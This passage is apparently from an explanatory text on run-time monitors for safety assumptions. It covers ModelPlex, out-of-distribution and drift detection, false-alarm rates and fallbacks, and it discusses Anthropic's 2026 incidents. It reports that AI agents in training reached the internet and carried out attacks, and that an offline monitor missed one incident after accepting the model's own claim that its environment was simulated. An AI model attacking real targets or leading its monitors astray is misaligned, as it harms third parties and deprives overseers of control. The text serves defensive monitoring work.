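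A commentary in SC Media recommends recording the environment version and the network policy actually in force for each run. If someone discovers a faulty version months later, the company can immediately list the affected runs. Anthropic had no such list and had to search hundreds of millions of transcripts for traces of internet access.

Most of what is known about the causes comes from the companies' own investigations. Anthropic has signed an agreement that gives METR access to transcripts and employees for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks. According to the Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic's use of AI in research is a separate project.

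### Deriving a monitor from a proof

A probe before the start can't detect a change ten hours into a run or halfway through a robot's journey, so engineers also need run-time monitors. They can write these by hand, but a handwritten monitor may check something slightly different from the assumption in their safety argument.

ModelPlex, a method that computer scientists Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer introduced in 2014, checks whether a system in operation fits the assumptions behind its safety proof. Engineers first write a mathematical description of the controller and its physical surroundings, and prove that the system stays safe whenever the description is true. ModelPlex then derives a formula from the description that relates one set of measurements to the next. If the measurements satisfy the formula, the description allows the step between them, so the proof covers that step. The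 formula contains only ordinary arithmetic, so a computer can evaluate it many times a second.

When the parcel robot brakes for T seconds without coming to a halt, a one-line monitor would be

v⁺ ≤ v − μgT

where v is its speed before those T seconds and v⁺ its speed afterwards. With a friction coefficient μ of 0.7, a robot travelling at 15 metres per second should slow to 14.3 or less within a tenth of a second. On a wet road with a coefficient of 0.4, it slows only to 14.6, so the monitor reports a violation.

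The alarm comes too late. By then the robot has travelled 9 of the 30 metres to the obstacle and needs another 27 to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 7 metres per second. A monitor is useful only if there is enough time to detect the problem and respond before the system causes harm. The engineers could have the robot brake briefly whenever it starts to rain, to measure the friction. If it measures a friction coefficient of 0.4, it can slow to 13.5 metres per second, which would let it stop in time.

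ModelPlex can also check a command before it takes effect. If a neural network chooses the robot's speed, for example, the monitor checks whether the proof allows each choice, and applies the brakes if it doesn't. The engineers then don't have to prove anything about the network, only about the monitor, the brakes and the road.

Such a monitor can even reveal some structural errors. The robot's designers assumed that obstacles stand still, which gives the check

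d⁺ ≥ d − vT

where d and d⁺ are successive distances to the obstacle. If a cyclist approaches at 5 metres per second, the distance shrinks by 2 metres in a tenth of a second instead of 1.5. The monitor detects this even though nobody thought of cyclists. But it wouldn't detect the hospital's glass door, because every laser reading agrees with the model until the robot hits the glass. A missing element has to change something the system measures.

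Measurement errors also limit how quickly a monitor can respond. Suppose the distance readings have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. If the robot raises an alarm whenever the distance shrinks by 0.25 metres more than expected, about 19% of checks will produce false alarms, which is almost two every second at ten checks a second. Over half a second, the cyclist's movement shrinks the distance by an extra 2.5 metres, far more than random error could explain, but the robot travels 7.5 metres while it waits.

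### Unfamiliar conditions and data

A system can also monitor whether it is within the limits of its operational design domain, provided it can measure the relevant conditions. The campus shuttle may operate in up to 5 millimetres of rain per hour. A gauge that averages over ten minutes will register a cloudburst late, so the makers might suspend the service at 4 millimetres per hour and resume only below 3. If the two thresholds were the same, rain hovering around that level would make the shuttle stop and start every few minutes. The shuttle should also check the forecast before it leaves, because rain could interrupt a trip that begins in dry weather.

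Learned systems often have no such written limits, so engineers compare new inputs with the training data. Out-of-distribution detection flags individual inputs that differ from that data. The simplest version is a range check, which would catch creatinine readings in the wrong unit.

Range checks miss unusual combinations of ordinary values. The Mahalanobis distance can detect these:

D = √[(x − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − m)]

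Here x is the new input, m is the average of the training data, and Σ describes how much the measurements vary separately and together. Suppose the readings from the parcel robot's two distance sensors each have a standard deviation of 5 metres, and the correlation between them is 0.99. In fog, sensor A gives an average reading and sensor B reads 5 metres too far. B's reading is only one standard deviation from its average, but D is about 7 because the two sensors hardly ever disagree this much.

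For images, engineers usually apply a measure like this to values inside the neural network rather than to the pixels. They may also treat low confidence from the network as a warning, although a network can be very confident about an image unlike any it has seen. A detection rate measured in tests applies only to the kinds of unfamiliar input the testers chose, so a monitor that flags every picture of snow may still miss images taken through a scratched lens.

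Drift detection looks for gradual changes across many inputs. In the triage software, a single missing blood pressure reading is not unusual. But suppose 5% of patients lacked a reading during development, and this week 36 of 400 (9%) do. If nothing had changed, a count this high would occur by chance in fewer than 1 in 1,000 weeks.

A change in the data may be harmless. If the hospital buys thermometers that report an extra decimal place, every temperature looks slightly different, but the ranks should hardly change. It is more dangerous when the environment changes but the input data do not. If the cardiac team no longer sees patients with chest pain immediately, more of them deteriorate while they wait. They still arrive with the same symptoms and measurements as before, so monitoring the inputs doesn't reveal the problem. The hospital can discover it only by following what happens to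 these patients.

### How often an alarm is right

When violations are rare, even a good monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an assumption fails in 1 of 10,000 hours, and the monitor detects 95% of the failures and raises a false alarm in 1% of the other hours. In 10,000 hours, it will average 0.95 true alarms and about 100 false ones (9,999 × 0.01), or about 105 false alarms for every true one.

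Better detection hardly helps, because even a monitor that caught every failure would raise 100 false alarms for each true one. To get down to one false alarm per true alarm, the engineers would have to reduce false alarms to about one every 10,500 hours.

They could instead add a second monitor with the same error rates and respond only when both raise an alarm. If the monitors' errors are independent, there are about 1.1 false alarms for each true one, but the pair detects only 90% of failures. Independence is a strong assumption, because two monitors that rely on the same faulty sensor will tend to be wrong at the same time.

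The same monitor can be very useful where problems are common. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to the environments in which it trains its models and flagged over 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks and misconfiguration. If 100 of 1,000 environments are faulty, a monitor that detects 95% of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will raise 95 true alarms and 9 false ones, so its alarms are worth taking seriously.

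People may still dismiss a warning. Anthropic found that human reviewers had rejected some correct warnings about training environments as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is tightening its criteria for dismissing warnings.

In a very large search, engineers can use a rough check first and a more careful one afterwards. Anthropic's first scan of 481 million transcripts flagged 1.9% of them, about 1.3 million for each of the seven runs that involved an incident. Many tasks legitimately show signs of internet access, so most of these flags weren't strictly false alarms. Reading the flagged transcripts at five minutes each would take one person about 380 years of full-time work, so the second stage also had to be automated.

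Anthropic later tested several monitors on its records of the three incidents it had disclosed in July:

| Monitor | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New live monitors | Block an action before it takes effect | Caught the behaviour reliably |
| Cyber classifiers from Claude Fable 5 | Block prohibited hacking activity | Would have blocked all three |
| Auto-mode classifiers | Block dangerous autonomous actions | Would have blocked two of the three |
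| New offline monitors | Examine the model's written reasoning afterwards | Missed one and caught the others |

The offline monitor missed an incident because it accepted the tested system's reasoning that the environment was simulated, even though that assumption was what needed checking. Engineers should take evidence about the environment from a source that the system can't influence, such as a record of network traffic.

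These results show that the monitors can recognise the kind of incident they were built to prevent. Three known cases are too few to estimate a detection rate for future ones. The results also don't measure false alarms, since a monitor that blocked every action would have caught all three cases too.

### Responding when a check fails

The best response to an alarm during a run depends on what the system is doing. The coding agent can stop safely while it reads a file, but stopping halfway through a database change may leave the data inconsistent, so it should first finish or undo the change. A car that stops in a freeway lane creates a new hazard, so it needs a plan for reaching a safe place.

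A fallback must not depend on the assumption that has just failed. Ariane 5's backup unit gave no protection because it was identical to the primary unit. If the triage software loses its network connection, switching to a model on a remote server won't help, but nurses can still rank patients by hand, though they need regular practice to do this well.

False alarms can also overload the people who answer them, as requests from Waymo's cars did during the blackout. Suppose each coding agent runs a monitor that raises a false alarm in 1% of hours. With 20 agents, the on-call engineer gets a false alarm about every five hours. With 1,000 agents, the engineer gets ten an hour, twice as many as one person can handle. The company could let the software deal with clear violations and send only the doubtful ones to a person.

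Engineers shouldn't rely on the system to notice the problem and stop. In one of the 2026 incidents, a research model concluded that its target was real and ended its attack. But when Anthropic restarted the model from earlier points in the run, it usually continued the attack, so the first result may have been luck.

The monitor may fail too. If it crashes, it sends no alarms, which looks the same as normal operation. A common solution is to have it send a signal every few seconds, and to stop the system if the signal doesn't arrive. Engineers can also test the monitor, for example by opening a forbidden connection to a harmless server and measuring how long the alarm takes.

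NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) similarly recommends that companies training or testing highly capable agents validate their monitors and verify containment before they restart an agent. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that operators should have a shutdown policy for monitor outages or tampering, and can place decoys in an environment to reveal an agent that has gone out of bounds. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, work should resume only when the company's leadership is satisfied with the risk. The practices are voluntary, and the US agencies published them only in October 2026, so there is little experience yet of how well they work.

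### Updating the safety case

Some false assumptions never trigger an immediate alarm, because each event looks harmless by itself. Engineers can catch such assumptions by setting a limit for each of the safety performance indicators that UL 4600 requires.

The hospital delivery robot's designers claimed that a broken lift and a low battery would coincide on only one trip in 10,000. An indicator for this claim counts the trips on which both occur, whether or not a delivery fails. If the claim is right, the chance of two or more such trips among the first 1,000 is about 1 in 200. But power faults cause both problems together, and the robot will have about five such trips among those 1,000. The count therefore reveals the mistake early, perhaps before any patient has to wait for medicine.

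Once an indicator exceeds its limit, the claim no longer supports the argument that the robot is safe enough. The engineers have to find out why, correct the environment model, recalculate the risk, and decide whether the robot may continue in the meantime. They might restrict it to deliveries on the ground floor, where it doesn't need the lift, until the charging dock has its own emergency power supply.
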